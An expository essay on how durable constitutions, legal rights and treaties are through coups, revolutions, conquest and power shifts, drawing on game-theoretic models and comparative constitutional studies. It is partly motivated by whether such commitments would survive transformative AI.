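# How durable are constitutions, legal rights and treaties through radical political change?

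## What it means for a constitution, a right or a treaty to last

Constitutions, legal rights, statutes and treaties are promises about how people will use power later. The people who later hold that power often did not make the promises, and some came to power by fighting those who did. A few such promises have held for centuries, but only half of national constitutions last more than nineteen years, according to *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, a comparative study by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton.

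The harder question is whether legal promises still count after a revolution overthrows a government, or after one state or company becomes far stronger than everyone around it. An average over both quiet and violent decades does not answer it. Historians and lawyers have long had reasons to ask this question. More recently, people who expect advanced AI to redistribute power have asked whether rules that governments write now would survive that change. Here, "legal commitment" means any constitution, right, statute or treaty that its makers meant to constrain later holders of power.

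### Four senses of lasting

A legal commitment can last in at least four senses. Its wording may remain more or less intact, the courts and officials of the day may recognise it as valid law, the people with power may obey it, and it may still do what its drafters wanted.

Mexico's constitution of 1917 shows how much the results of these tests can differ. It has been in legal force for more than a century, though legislators have rewritten much of the text. But Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2006), in *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, an early draft from the same project, point out that it did not match political practice until the 1940s. It delivered no political competition, if that was one of its aims, until amendments in the 1990s.

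The meaning of survival statistics depends on which sense of "lasting" a researcher uses. Elkins and colleagues count a constitution's life from its entry into force to its suspension or formal replacement. They considered counting until it stopped mattering in practice, but they lacked the measure of practical effect this would have required for every country since 1789. Their statistics therefore measure how long constitutions stay legally in force, and thirty years in which a dictator ignores a constitution but leaves it in force still count toward its lifespan.

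A constitution's text can outlast its legal force. Thailand's 1997 constitution was drafted with wide public participation, and many people considered it a model of design. A bloodless coup ended its legal force in 2006, after nine years, without any need to change the text, which anyone can still read.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pure Theory of Law* uses a Californian example to explain where legal force comes from. A state statute is valid because the California constitution lets the legislature enact it, and the California constitution is valid because the US Constitution authorises it. Nothing higher authorises the US Constitution. Its drafters wrote that it is the supreme law of the land, but the drafters of any document can write that. The jurist Hans Kelsen held that at this point lawyers have to presuppose a "basic norm" that makes the constitution binding. The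 basic norm settles who may make law and how, but leaves the substance open. Kelsen wrote in *The Dynamic Aspect of Law* that "any kind of content might be law". He also made validity depend on efficacy, so that when people by and large stop acting on a legal order, its rules lose their validity.

If Kelsen is right, a successful revolution ends the old constitution's legal force, and lawyers under the new regime presuppose the validity of the new legal order instead. Legal force then cannot by itself protect a constitution from revolution, because it depends on people generally obeying the constitution, which they stop doing when a revolution succeeds.

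A legal commitment can remain in force and be followed to the letter yet no longer serve its purpose. Cullen O'Keefe, who wrote about agreements meant to survive the arrival of advanced AI, borrows a case from contract law. A business rents a neon sign for years ahead, then war breaks out and the authorities restrict lighting at night. Both sides could still perform the contract, but the renter would be paying for a dark sign. O'Keefe therefore calls an agreement "stable" when it preserves its drafters' intent, which is the most demanding of the four senses.

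### Who can change each form, and who enforces it

The main legal forms differ in how hard they are to change. They differ less than one might expect in who stands behind them.

| Form | What it is | Who can change it | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution | The highest law of a state, which sets up its institutions and limits them | Whoever the amending procedure names, often a legislative supermajority, the voters, or both | Courts, for as long as officials and soldiers heed them |
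| Entrenched right | A right that the constitution puts beyond the reach of an ordinary majority | The same bodies; under an eternity clause, nobody by lawful amendment | The same courts, with the same dependence |
| Ordinary statute | A law that a legislature makes by its normal procedure | Any later legislature, by the same procedure | Courts and police, against private persons and firms |
| Treaty | A written agreement between states under international law | The parties, by agreement among themselves | Mostly the other parties, for instance by suspending their own performance |

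Elkins and colleagues count a document as a constitution if it calls itself the constitution or basic law, contains provisions that make it the highest law, or changes the basic pattern of authority by establishing or suspending an executive or legislature. The last condition is broad enough that, on a plain reading, a junta's decree closing parliament can qualify.

Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than ordinary law. In the United States, an amendment normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then ratification by three-quarters of the states. Members of Congress have proposed nearly 12,000 amendments since 1789, and twenty-seven have been ratified. The constitutions of Germany, Brazil and the Czech Republic go further, with eternity clauses that forbid amending certain principles. These clauses block lawful change, but they can't physically stop people who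 are willing to act unlawfully.

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) defines a treaty as a written agreement between states, so a deal between a government and an AI company is not one. A treaty in force binds its parties, who must perform it in good faith and may not use their domestic law as an excuse for breaking it. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, an amendment to a multilateral treaty does not bind a party that declines to join it. Formally, a party to a treaty with no exit clause may withdraw only if the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it, and must give twelve months' notice.

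Goldsmith and Levinson (2009) argue in *Law for States* that constitutions and treaties both lack an enforcer above the state, although this is commonly seen as a reason to consider only treaties a weaker kind of law. Ordinary domestic law works because a state with a monopoly on legitimate force stands ready to coerce people who disobey. A constitutional court has no army, so when it rules against a powerful president it depends on other officials to carry out the ruling. Goldsmith and Levinson therefore group constitutional and international law together as "public law", or law for states, and distinguish both from the ordinary law that states apply to everyone else. Levinson (2024) develops the argument at book length in *Law for Leviathan*.

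Goldsmith and Levinson say they are less interested in judging the doubts than in showing that the doubts apply to both kinds of law alike, so their argument doesn't establish that either kind is weak. They also note that statutes binding the government itself are an awkward case in between. These statutes have a clear author and a clear text, but the government would have to enforce them against itself.

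A statute that regulates an AI company looks like the safest form in the table because courts and police enforce it, but they can do so only while the state is stronger than the company. If the company became stronger than the state, or if the government took over the technology and used it, the statute would be in the same position as a treaty or a constitution, with nobody above the strongest party to enforce it. Goldsmith and Levinson quote the political theorist Stephen Holmes, who states the underlying puzzle as "why do people with guns obey people without guns?"

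### How the law changes and how power changes

Legal change and political change come in several kinds, and it is a mistake to assume that they go together.

Amendment changes a constitution through the constitution's own procedure, and replacement puts a new one in its place. The official label does not always show which of the two happened. South Korea has had six republics, each with a complete constitutional overhaul that formally counted as an amendment, while Cambodia may have done the reverse in 1989 by giving a lightly altered text a new name. Elkins and colleagues therefore record the official label and also judge for themselves whether the system really changed. Replacement and amendment also seem to have different causes. *Replacing and Amending Constitutions*, a statistical study of Latin America, links replacement to frequent constitutional crises, to designs that concentrate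 power, and to politicians' inability to adapt the old text by amendment or judicial interpretation. It links frequent amendment to long and detailed texts, and to how a rigid amendment procedure interacts with a fragmented party system.

A commitment can be undone without anyone breaking the law, so legality is a poor sign that it is safe. Landau and Dixon's *Constraining Constitutional Change* describes "abusive" constitutional change, in which would-be autocrats use amendment or replacement to extend term limits or weaken the courts. They may follow the required procedure exactly in order to remove the checks it was meant to protect.

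A rupture is a change of regime outside the existing legal rules. In a coup, a small group, usually with military backing, seizes the government. In a revolution, a broader movement overthrows the regime and tries to remake the institutions. In a conquest, a foreign power changes the regime by force. A rupture does not always end the constitution, since new rulers sometimes find the old text useful. A country can also replace its constitution in an orderly way, without a rupture.

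The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on Succession of States in Respect of Treaties* (1978) defines state succession as the replacement of one state by another in responsibility for the international relations of a territory, as happens in decolonisation. A revolution inside a continuing state doesn't count, and the International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Succession of States in Respect of Treaties with Commentaries* (1974) explains that the drafters chose the word "States" to exclude changes of government. The convention also applies only to successions that conform to international law, so it gives no rules for unlawful conquest, where someone relying on an old treaty might most want them.

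A power shift is a large change in the relative strength of the parties to a commitment. It can happen without a coup or a new constitution. A government may stay in office under the same constitution, with its treaties still in force, but become able to ignore them with few consequences. Such a shift has no definite date and may never come before a court, so a dataset that records only coups and new constitutions will miss it. Much of the worry about AI concerns this kind of change.

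The hazard rate is the chance that something ends in a given year, given that it has lasted until then. At a constant hazard of 5 percent a year, about 60 percent of constitutions would survive ten years and about 36 percent would survive twenty. Real hazards vary, though. In an invented case, the hazard is 2 percent in calm years and 50 percent in a year of revolution, and revolutions come once in twenty-five years. The average hazard is then just under 4 percent, far below the hazard during a revolution. A commitment may therefore have a long record because it is sturdy or only because it has met few ruptures.

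### Transformative AI and the practical question

Transformative AI is AI that changes society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The term comes from Karnofsky (2016), *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky also gave a more detailed definition, which any one of the following would meet: AI that could do all the work of human scientists in developing another epoch-making technology; AI that could do, at similar cost, the jobs that made up most of the world's employment or wages in 2016; or surveillance, autonomous weapons or other AI-centred technology that itself drove a transition of that size. The definition is based on AI's effects, so a system could qualify while lacking many human abilities.

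This definition is loose. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) objects that it is far from obvious what change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would consist of. Open Philanthropy itself later reported that most people who encounter the phrase misunderstand it, partly because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" has made it sound milder. The intended claim is that daily life, work and the distribution of power would be as different from today's as industrial society was from what came before.

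Whether a law or treaty will last matters to someone deciding today whether to spend years on it. Its value is roughly *B* + *pV*, where *B* is the good it does before the transition, *V* is the good it would do afterwards if the people who come out on top complied, and *p* is the probability that they comply. For a rule about reporting accidents at AI companies, most of the value may be in *B*, so *p* hardly matters. For a treaty that promises every country a share of the wealth from AI, nearly all the value is in *pV*. Even if signatories generally keep their word, *p* may be low, because it depends on the winners, who are best placed to break the commitment.

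Doubt about *p* can also prevent a deal. *Law-Following AI 3* argues that parties would be much more willing to sign agreements before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at any intellectual task) if they had some assurance that the agreements would be carried out afterward. A rival who expects a promise to lapse has little reason to offer anything in return.

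History seems the natural source for an estimate of *p*. *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times* (O'Keefe, 2019) surveys legal tools for preserving an agreement's intent through the transition. O'Keefe writes that an analysis of how legal arrangements and institutions held up through similar periods "would be valuable", but he does not offer one. He also cautions that there may be no clear line between before and after the transition, as there was none in earlier revolutions.

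The historical record is also limited, because the whole statistical history of written national constitutions falls during or after a single transition of the size Karnofsky had in mind, the industrial revolution. The draft by Elkins and colleagues counts 736 constitutions since 1789, when that revolution was already under way in Britain. The record does include many smaller upheavals, such as coups, revolutions, conquests, and the rise or decline of states whose treaties stayed in force.

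## Theory: why the powerful would keep a legal promise

A constitution that survived one coup may not survive the next. The plotters had military force on their side, so presumably nobody forced them to keep it, and nobody can judge its chances in another coup without some idea of why they did.

Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, asks why a popular president would obey a constitutional limit on fighting a war that he and most of the country think is vital. In Levinson's view, pointing to the courts doesn't answer the question, because they have no force of their own and we would still have to explain why the president obeys them. Thomas Hobbes had made the general point in 1651, when he argued that a sovereign who can repeal laws can free himself from any law that troubles him.

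James Madison had the same worry when he helped design the US Constitution. He told Thomas Jefferson in 1788 that majorities in every state had repeatedly violated their bills of rights, which he called "parchment barriers". If a rebellion frightened both the public and the government, he expected them to suspend habeas corpus (a prisoner's right to have a court review the detention) even if a written rule forbade it. His remedy was to arrange elections and offices so that people with an interest in protecting a right would also have the power to do so.

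Levinson argues that this plan works only if the people who hold power under the rules want to keep the promise and the rules that give them power are hard to overturn. Madison never explained why they would be hard to overturn. A majority strong enough to violate a minority's rights might also be strong enough to abolish the senate or court that protects those rights. The Federalist Party ran into this problem after it lost the election of 1800 and filled the courts with its own judges to keep some influence. Jefferson's party repealed the Judiciary Act of 1801, began impeaching Federalist judges, and frightened the Supreme Court into compliance.

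A promise with no outside enforcer therefore lasts only if it is self-enforcing, meaning that each party able to break it prefers to keep it. Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012), in *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions*, apply this test to democracy and estimate that democratic constitutions have a half-life of sixteen years. Anyone can call a constitution self-enforcing once it has lasted, so a useful theory has to identify in advance what would make powerful people prefer to comply.

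### Why people keep arrangements they dislike

Levinson collects several answers from economics and political science, one of which is coordination. People with opposed interests may still prefer a settled rule to a fight over every decision, just as drivers care more about agreeing on a side of the road than about which side it is. The losers of an election may accept the result because the alternative is civil war. People will tolerate a worse rule when a breakdown would do them more harm.

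Another answer is reciprocity. Two parties that expect to alternate in office may both leave the courts independent, since each expects to need them when out of power. This works only if both parties care enough about the future, both can tell cooperation from cheating, and neither expects the alternation to end.

People also invest in the arrangements they live under. Parties organise themselves around a particular electoral system, and campaign groups hire lawyers who know how to win in a particular court. Much of that investment would be worthless under different rules, so these groups resist change, and they have more to lose the longer the rules last. Some arrangements also strengthen their own support. Tax relief on mortgage interest creates homeowners who defend it, and people who have gained the vote will not vote to lose it. Levinson adds that habit also helps keep rules in place,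 because people eventually stop thinking of them as something they could change.

Dragu and Polborn (2021), in *The Administrative Foundation of the Rule of Law*, focus on the officials who would have to carry out an illegal order. A ruler can't personally arrest thousands of people, and officials may refuse to do it if they expect to be punished for the violation once the ruler falls, or if they expect their colleagues to refuse. A legal limit can then hold even against a ruler who doesn't care about it, although this protection would weaken if machines did the officials' work.

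I see no reason to doubt that these mechanisms operate in ordinary politics, but they are less reassuring about radical change, because most of them depend on the future resembling the present. A party that expects never to lose again has no selfish reason to spare the courts. A faction that would win a civil war quickly and with few losses has less reason to accept an election it lost. A revolution that exiles the old parties and lobbies removes the people who protected the old rules because they had invested in them. The institutions a new regime needs immediately, such as tax offices and local courts, probably survive best, since replacing them would be slow and expensive.

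### Rules about who decides, and rules about what they decide

Social scientists commonly assume that institutions (the rules about who makes decisions and how) outlast policies (the decisions themselves). Levinson looked for an explanation in the literature and found none. There is no obvious reason for a difference, since pensioners defend Social Security just as parties defend an electoral system.

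Levinson's own tentative explanation is that an institution makes many decisions, most of which nobody can foresee. Suppose a group loses 3 units from a law it hates but expects to gain 2 from each of two later votes in the same legislature. It would overturn the law alone if it could, but it would not overturn the legislature to do it. His example is a divided university faculty that cannot agree on any single appointment, yet defers to an appointments committee because each faction expects to get some of the candidates it wants most.

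Levinson concedes that a group could get a similar effect by bargaining over a large package of policies at once, though nobody can list in advance everything that will need deciding. He concludes only that the usual assumption has some plausibility. His argument also depends on uncertainty about who will win. The legislature is of no use to a group that knows it will lose every future vote, or to one that no longer needs anyone's agreement.

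Formal entrenchment matters less in this account than lawyers tend to suppose. Levinson holds that it is neither necessary nor sufficient to make a rule hard to change in practice. On one reading, Democrats in Congress who expected to lose the presidency used the US Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, an ordinary statute, to make it hard for agencies to undo the New Deal. The US Constitution is very hard to amend, yet Americans have greatly expanded federal power and the president's role in foreign affairs without changing its text.

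### A ruler and two groups

Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. A ruler can rob group A, group B or both. A group gives something up by resisting, and resistance succeeds only if both groups resist.

*Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012) uses a version of this problem in which a robbed group loses 6. The ruler gets 3 of that and the rest is wasted. If he robs only one group, he gives 1 of his 3 to the other. Suppose also that a group loses 1 by resisting, whether or not the resistance succeeds. The groups gain or lose the following amounts, compared with a year in which the ruler robs neither.

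| | Ruler robs both groups | Ruler robs A and pays B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither resists | A −6, B −6 | A −6, B +1 |
| Only A resists | A −7, B −6 | A −7, B +1 |
| Only B resists | A −6, B −7 | A −6, B 0 |
| Both resist | A −1, B −1 | A −1, B −1 |

When the ruler robs both groups, each wants to resist if the other will. If A thinks B will resist with probability *q*, A expects to lose 7 − 6*q* by resisting and 6 by submitting, so A resists when *q* is above one-sixth. If resisting cost 5 instead of 1, A would resist only if *q* were above five-sixths.

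A constitutional line can help by raising *q*, and for this purpose its clarity matters more than its wisdom. Suppose a president postpones an election for six months. Both groups may be angry, but neither knows whether the other sees the delay as an attack or as a sensible precaution. If the constitution sets the date his term ends, everyone can see that he has overstayed, and everyone knows that the others can see it. Madison similarly described a bill of rights as "a signal for rousing & uniting the superior force of the community".

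A clear constitution helps much less when the ruler robs only group A. Group B may know that the ruler has broken the constitution, but it gains a bribe of 1 by staying out and loses 1 by joining a successful resistance, so it stays out. A expects this, so it submits too. In a single encounter, B would stay out even without the bribe, because it would lose 1 by resisting and nothing by submitting.

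B has a reason to help only if it might be a target later. Suppose that a group which stands aside once can never count on help again, and that the ruler then robs both groups every year. By resisting today, B gives up 2 (the bribe of 1 and the cost of 1) and avoids losing 6 in every later year. If B values next year at a fraction *d* of this year, resistance pays when 6*d*/(1 − *d*) is at least 2, so *d* must be at least one-quarter. Cason and Mui give the same threshold. It is low, and if both groups meet it and expect each other to follow the strategy, the ruler gains nothing by trying to rob either. With a resistance cost of 5, the threshold rises to one-half. If resistance could not succeed however much the groups gave up, the constitution would have nothing to coordinate.

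This happy result is only one possible outcome of the repeated game. The groups can also submit permanently. Cason and Mui point out that the ruler, too, can respond to what happened in earlier rounds, by threatening to make any bystander who helps the victim his next victim.

They tested this with 378 students in 42 sessions, describing the choices in neutral terms and paying real money. With repetition alone, leaders still chose to divide and conquer at least half the time. In the eight-round games that settled into robbery, 13 leaders had met joint resistance in the first round, and 10 of them then turned on the former bystander. Bystanders resisted more often when the experimenters shuffled the players' labels so that the leader could not single them out. Letting the two subordinates exchange private messages reduced robbery substantially, mainly because the victim could learn whether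 the bystander intended to help. Cason and Mui (2015), in *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game*, later replaced each individual with a small group and found the same rates of robbery and resistance.

The experiments show that subordinates gain from knowing each other's intentions, which supports Weingast's diagnosis. They included no constitution, so they didn't test his remedy, which relies on a written rule to supply that knowledge. The subjects were also students who risked only a few dollars, far less than people risk when they resist an army.

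### When one side is about to become stronger

In Weingast's game, the ruler and the groups keep the same strength from year to year. A different problem arises when one party is growing stronger and both know it. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) and Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) are the standard treatments of this problem between states.

Suppose two parties share a prize worth 1 a year and have agreed to split it evenly. Either can fight instead. The winner takes the whole prize from then on, and each side loses 0.1 a year from the damage. A party whose chance of winning is *p* expects *p* − 0.1 a year from fighting, against 0.5 from the deal, so it keeps the deal only while *p* is at most 0.6. If *p* rises to 0.9, fighting is worth 0.8 and the party breaks the deal.

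The stronger party may not have to fight. The weaker party now expects to get nothing from a war, so it will accept almost any new terms, and the stronger party will insist on at least 0.8. An observer might then record a peaceful renegotiation and no violation, even though the original promise has failed.

More generally, a party with share *s* keeps the deal while its chance of winning a conflict, *p*, is no greater than *s* plus the cost of conflict. A deal survives a power shift more easily if its shares adjust as power shifts, or if fighting would be ruinous. With a conflict cost of 0.4, even a party with a 0.9 chance of winning would keep an even split.

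In the year before the shift, each side still has an even chance of winning. The party about to weaken expects 0.4 a year if it fights at once. If it waits, it gets 0.5 that year and at most 0.2 in each later year. Over two years, fighting yields 0.8, compared with at most 0.7 for waiting. Over eleven years, the totals are 4.4 and at most 2.5.

The rising party would like to prevent this war. It could hand over the whole prize this year, but that would only bring the weakening party's total to 3 over the eleven years. A believable promise to keep splitting the prize evenly would give each party 5.5, which is better than war for both. The promise is not believable because both parties know the rising party will prefer to break it once its chance of winning reaches 0.9. This is the commitment problem, in which a deal that both parties want today fails because one of them will later have the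 power and the motive to break it. The weakening party might also act early without going to war, by sabotaging its rival, seizing emergency powers or refusing to sign anything.

The same problem arises inside countries. Levinson discusses Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's explanation of why the franchise expanded in nineteenth-century Britain. Crowds could threaten revolution only temporarily, and the elite's promises of redistribution would lapse once the crowds went home. The elite therefore gave poorer people the vote, which transferred some political power to them. Levinson asks why the elite could not take back the vote as easily as it could end redistribution. If the poor were too weak to defend redistribution, they might also be too weak to defend democracy. Acemoglu and Robinson hint at an answer based on investment and feedback, since parties and voters organise around elections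 once they have them. That seems plausible, but only if they have enough time to organise before the elite tries to reverse the concession.

The United States before 1861 shows that a stable pact can also be monstrous, since this one protected slavery. Politicians kept the numbers of free and slave states equal, which gave the South a veto in the Senate. *American Civil War Project* treats this balance rule as a credible commitment that the national government would not harm slavery. Crises followed whenever the country had to extend the balance to new territories. Compromises in 1820 and 1850 preserved it, but an attempt in 1861 failed. Secession fits the model of a weakening party that acts before its position gets worse. Mittal and Weingast (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions*, judge that American constitutional democracy was otherwise self-enforcing by about 1800.

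Limiting what a party can lose reduces its motive to act early. Law & Liberty's *The Stability of Constitutions* describes this as the "limit condition" in Weingast's work. People who think a government threatens their property or safety will often support action outside the constitution, so a government that can do less to its opponents gives them less reason to overthrow it. But the limit must also survive the shift in power.

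### Does rigidity protect a constitution or endanger it?

Huq (2014), in *The Function of Article V*, argues that the US Constitution's demanding amendment procedure may have helped it survive its first decades, even if people obeyed it only while it suited them. He treats a constitution as a long-term contract between powerful groups, each of which could leave, for instance by seceding. The contract is incomplete because its drafters can't foresee every dispute. It succeeds only if the groups then invest in national institutions, but this exposes them to hold-up, where one group waits until another has invested and then demands better terms.

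In an invented example, a group can spend 4 on a national bank that will return 6 to it under the present constitution. Once the group has spent the 4, a rival threatens to wreck the arrangement unless an amendment gives the rival half the return. The group will agree because 3 is better than nothing, but it ends up with a loss of 1. If it expects this to happen, it won't build the bank. A procedure that makes such an amendment nearly impossible makes the investment worthwhile by letting the group keep the 6. Each investment then gives the group more to lose by leaving, which encourages others to invest.

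Huq's examples of such investments are the early national parties and the Bank of the United States. He calls his argument a "possibility theorem" and does not claim to have proved that the amendment rule had this effect. He also thinks the benefit was limited to the early republic, and that courts and statutes later supplied the flexibility the text lacked.

The opposing view is that rigid constitutions are more likely to be replaced, because circumstances change and a group that cannot amend an outdated constitution may decide to get rid of it. Huq himself acknowledges that comparative studies have found that rigid constitutions tend not to last as long.

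The two arguments may apply to demands of different sizes. Suppose that replacing a constitution would take 5 units of effort and risk, and that a group would accept up to 3 to get the change it wants. If amendment takes 1, the group amends. If amendment takes 4, it gives up, and rigidity has protected the constitution. Now suppose that the group would accept up to 8. It still amends if amendment takes 4, but if amendment takes 7, it does better to replace the whole constitution. Rigidity therefore stops smaller demands but pushes groups with larger ones towards replacement. A power shift makes replacement more likely, because the rising group can demand more and can replace the constitution more easily. Judges can provide an alternative by reinterpreting the constitution, but this changes the legal effect of its words even though the text stays the same.

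### What the theories predict

It is easy to fit any of these theories to a case after the event, so their general predictions are more useful.

- Rules about who decides should outlast promises about particular outcomes. Obedience is a better test of this than wording, because a new ruler loses little by copying out a right that he does not intend to respect.
- Rights whose holders already belong to a union, church or party should fare better than rights held by scattered individuals, who have no easy way of finding out whether others will resist.
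- Rulers should pick off isolated groups and buy the silence of the rest. An open attack on everyone at once should be rarer, and should come mostly from rulers who think that resistance will fail.
- The hazard rate should fall as a constitution ages and people invest in it. A rupture that removes those people should undo much of the benefit of age.
- Treaties should fail when a party's strength outgrows what the treaty gives it, and sometimes earlier, at the hands of the party in decline. Arms control is a fairly direct test, since governments count each other's weapons.
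- Rigid constitutions should do well against small demands and badly against large ones, so an average effect of rigidity could hide two opposite effects.

A high rate of compliance would not by itself show that legal promises restrain anyone. Governments may mostly promise what they already intend to do, and parties keep a self-enforcing promise because it is in their interest. Distinguishing restraint from these other explanations requires cases in which a party's interests or strength changed after it made the promise. The strongest evidence comes from cases where the party by then had little to lose by breaking it.

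## Comparing the texts of old and new constitutions

When a constitution loses its legal force, much of its content may reappear in the one that replaces it. In *Military Occupations and their Constitutional Residue* (2008), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton compared constitutions by the topics they cover. On average, a new constitution matched its predecessor on 81 percent of topics, compared with 70 percent for constitutions from different countries.

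The 81 percent figure suggests that much of a replaced constitution survives in its successor, but the 70 percent figure suggests that much of the similarity would exist anyway. Both figures measure only the survival of text, and a new ruler gives up little by keeping old text.

### How researchers measure similarity

Those percentages are based on inventory similarity, the share of topics that two constitutions either both address or both omit. Suppose a list has ten topics. Both constitutions address five of them and both omit two. One topic appears only in the old constitution and two appear only in the new one. The constitutions match on seven of the ten topics, so they score 0.70.

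Chance alone would produce much of that agreement. The old constitution covers six of the ten topics and the new one covers seven. If the drafters had picked the same number of topics at random, the texts would still have matched on 54 percent of topics on average. Pearson's phi is a stricter measure that allows for this. If *a* topics appear in both texts, *d* in neither, and *b* and *c* in only one or the other, phi is (*ad* − *bc*) divided by the square root of (*a* + *b*)(*c* + *d*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*). It runs from −1 to 1, and here it is only about 0.36.

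Edit distance is the smallest number of words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one passage into another. Dividing that number by the length of the longer passage and subtracting the result from 1 gives a similarity score between 0 and 1.

Researchers use topic models to try to get closer to the meaning of the texts. A program finds groups of words that tend to occur together in a large collection of texts, treats each group as a topic, and describes every constitution as a mixture of topics. An old constitution might be 60 percent about institutions and 40 percent about rights, while its successor is split evenly between them. The researcher then calculates how much the two mixtures differ.

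The table applies all three measures to an invented clause, "Courts shall protect press freedom".

| What the new constitution has instead | Inventory similarity | Edit similarity | Topic model |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Courts may protect press freedom" | Match | 0.8 | Almost identical |
| "Judges must safeguard journalists' liberty" | Match | 0 | Probably close |
| Nothing about the press | Mismatch | 0 | Slightly less about rights |

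Changing "shall" to "may" removes the guarantee, yet the two clauses score as closely similar on all three measures. The clause about judges and journalists keeps the guarantee, but its edit similarity is zero because it shares no words with the original. Researchers can reduce such errors by reading the passages themselves, though this is slow with hundreds of constitutions.

### How much a successor keeps

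The gap between 81 and 70 percent probably overstates how much new constitutions inherit from their predecessors. The 70 percent is an average over pairs from every period, including Liberia's constitution of 1825 and Mozambique's of 2004, which match on only 41 percent of topics. Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2012), in *Comments on Law and Versteeg's The Declining Influence of the United States*, report that the gap in years between two constitutions is the most consistently strong predictor of how similar they are. A fairer benchmark would be the similarity between each new constitution and foreign constitutions from about the same date as its predecessor.

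Latin American countries have replaced their constitutions often over two centuries, which makes the region a good place to study how new constitutions differ from old ones. Elkins and colleagues asked whether replacement updates a constitution or merely adjusts the founding text at the margins. They compared the US Constitution, an early model for the region, with 238 Latin American constitutions written between 1789 and 2006. Similarity to the US text peaked in the middle of the nineteenth century and then declined, somewhat faster in the early twentieth. They concluded that drafters had steadily added new elements. The comparison shows the region moving away from an old foreign model, which is only indirect evidence of how much each country kept of its own previous constitution.

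An official replacement may also change very little. In *Constitutional Amendment Versus Constitutional Replacement*, Law and Whalen (2020) examined more than 1,000 constitutional changes over fifteen years using latent semantic analysis, another technique that infers similarity of meaning from patterns of word use. On average, replacements changed a larger share of the text than amendments, but the labels were unreliable in individual cases. Some amendments were so extensive that they amounted to unlabelled replacements. More often, a "new" constitution was the old one with minor changes. Statistics that count every formal replacement as the death of a constitution therefore include some whose text survived almost unchanged.

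Law and Whalen also found that the longer a country had gone without changing its constitution, the larger the next change tended to be. This fits the argument that when a constitution is hard to amend, demands for change build up until someone rewrites it, though the pattern alone doesn't show that the difficulty of amendment caused the delay.

In *Measuring Long Run Constitutional Textual Entrenchment and Its Effects*, a conference draft, Alston and Correia measured the distance between each of 597 constitutions and its predecessor, then summed these distances over each country's entire history. They also compared each country's first constitution with its current one, and found that the two differed more where the first had been short-lived. Early instability may make later instability more likely, or the conditions that brought down the first constitution may have persisted under the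 second.

Countries with more cumulative textual change also have weaker governance today. On two of the draft's three distance measures, they also have lower incomes and human development. Alston and Correia rightly hesitate to claim that textual change causes any of this, because badly governed countries have more crises in which to replace a constitution. Their total could also be the same for one enormous break and several modest rewrites, which have very different implications for the survival of a legal commitment.

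### When the people in charge change

Revolutionaries have more reason than most drafters to reject what came before. Two researchers tested whether their constitutions really differ, using 36 that followed revolutions and 162 that countries adopted without one. They matched the revolutionary cases with countries that had looked similar beforehand, and compared how the two groups' constitutions changed. Comparing revolutionary constitutions only with the ones they replaced would have been misleading, because the new ones are longer but constitutions everywhere have been getting longer.

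They found some evidence that revolutionary constitutions were easier to amend. In other respects the designs looked much alike. But democracy was considerably more likely to follow a revolutionary constitution. Both results held when they excluded revolutions tied to the end of colonial rule or the fall of the Soviet Union.

The finding of similar design is weaker than it sounds. Because of gaps in the data, most tests of constitutional design used only 16 to 21 of the 36 revolutionary cases, and only one measure of democracy covered all 36. With about 18 cases, a test would often miss a difference as large as half the typical spread between countries. The data also start around 1950, so they exclude the French and Russian revolutions. Even conclusive evidence of no difference would show only that revolutionary constitutions resemble other new constitutions in features such as length and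 rigidity. They could still keep almost none of the text they replaced.

The democracy result is better supported, but it probably has little to do with constitutional drafting. If the texts were broadly alike, the more likely explanation is that a successful revolution removes a ruler who was blocking democracy.

*Sticky Legacies* (Miller, Aroca and colleagues, 2016) collects the constitutions of thirty-two US states up to 1907 and compares those of six states section by section. Alabama, one of the six, adopted six constitutions between 1819 and 1901, a period in which it left the United States, lost a civil war and rejoined. Of the 117 sections in its first constitution, 55 (47 percent) still had a recognisable descendant in 1907, but only 14 had essentially the same wording. Minnesota, which amended a single constitution instead of replacing it, kept 96 percent of its original sections.

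The text of Alabama's constitution changed least in 1861, even though the state was seceding from one federation and joining another. The typical section did not change at all. Miller and colleagues explain that most seceding states replaced "United" with "Confederate" in their constitutions and added further protection for slavery. In 1875, after the federal government had returned control to white Southerners, the drafters started largely afresh. They added or deleted at least half the sections compared.

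Secession was the larger break in law, but the same slaveholding elite stayed in power through it. By 1875, power within the state had changed hands twice, first to the governments of Reconstruction (the period of federal supervision after the war) and then away from them. So in Alabama, changes in the text seem to have depended more on who controlled the state than on legal continuity. The constitution of 1901 is an exception, because the party that had held power since the 1870s rewrote much of the text again.

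### Constitutions written under occupation

Most military occupations have not produced a new constitution, though conquest ought to be the hardest test for an old one, since the occupier can dictate its replacement. Elkins identified 107 military occupations of sovereign states since 1789. Only 26 produced new constitutions during the occupation or within two years of its end. Some of those produced several, for a total of 42.

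Constitutions written under foreign occupation resembled their domestic predecessors more than the occupier's own constitution. They matched their predecessors on 80 percent of topics, almost the same as the 81 percent for replacement constitutions in general. They matched the occupier's constitution on 75 percent, only a little above the figure for unrelated countries. Afghanistan's 1987 constitution, written under Soviet supervision, matched its Afghan predecessor on 82 percent of topics and the Soviet constitution on 67 percent. Its 2004 constitution, written under American supervision, matched its Afghan predecessor on 80 percent and the US constitution on 58 percent.

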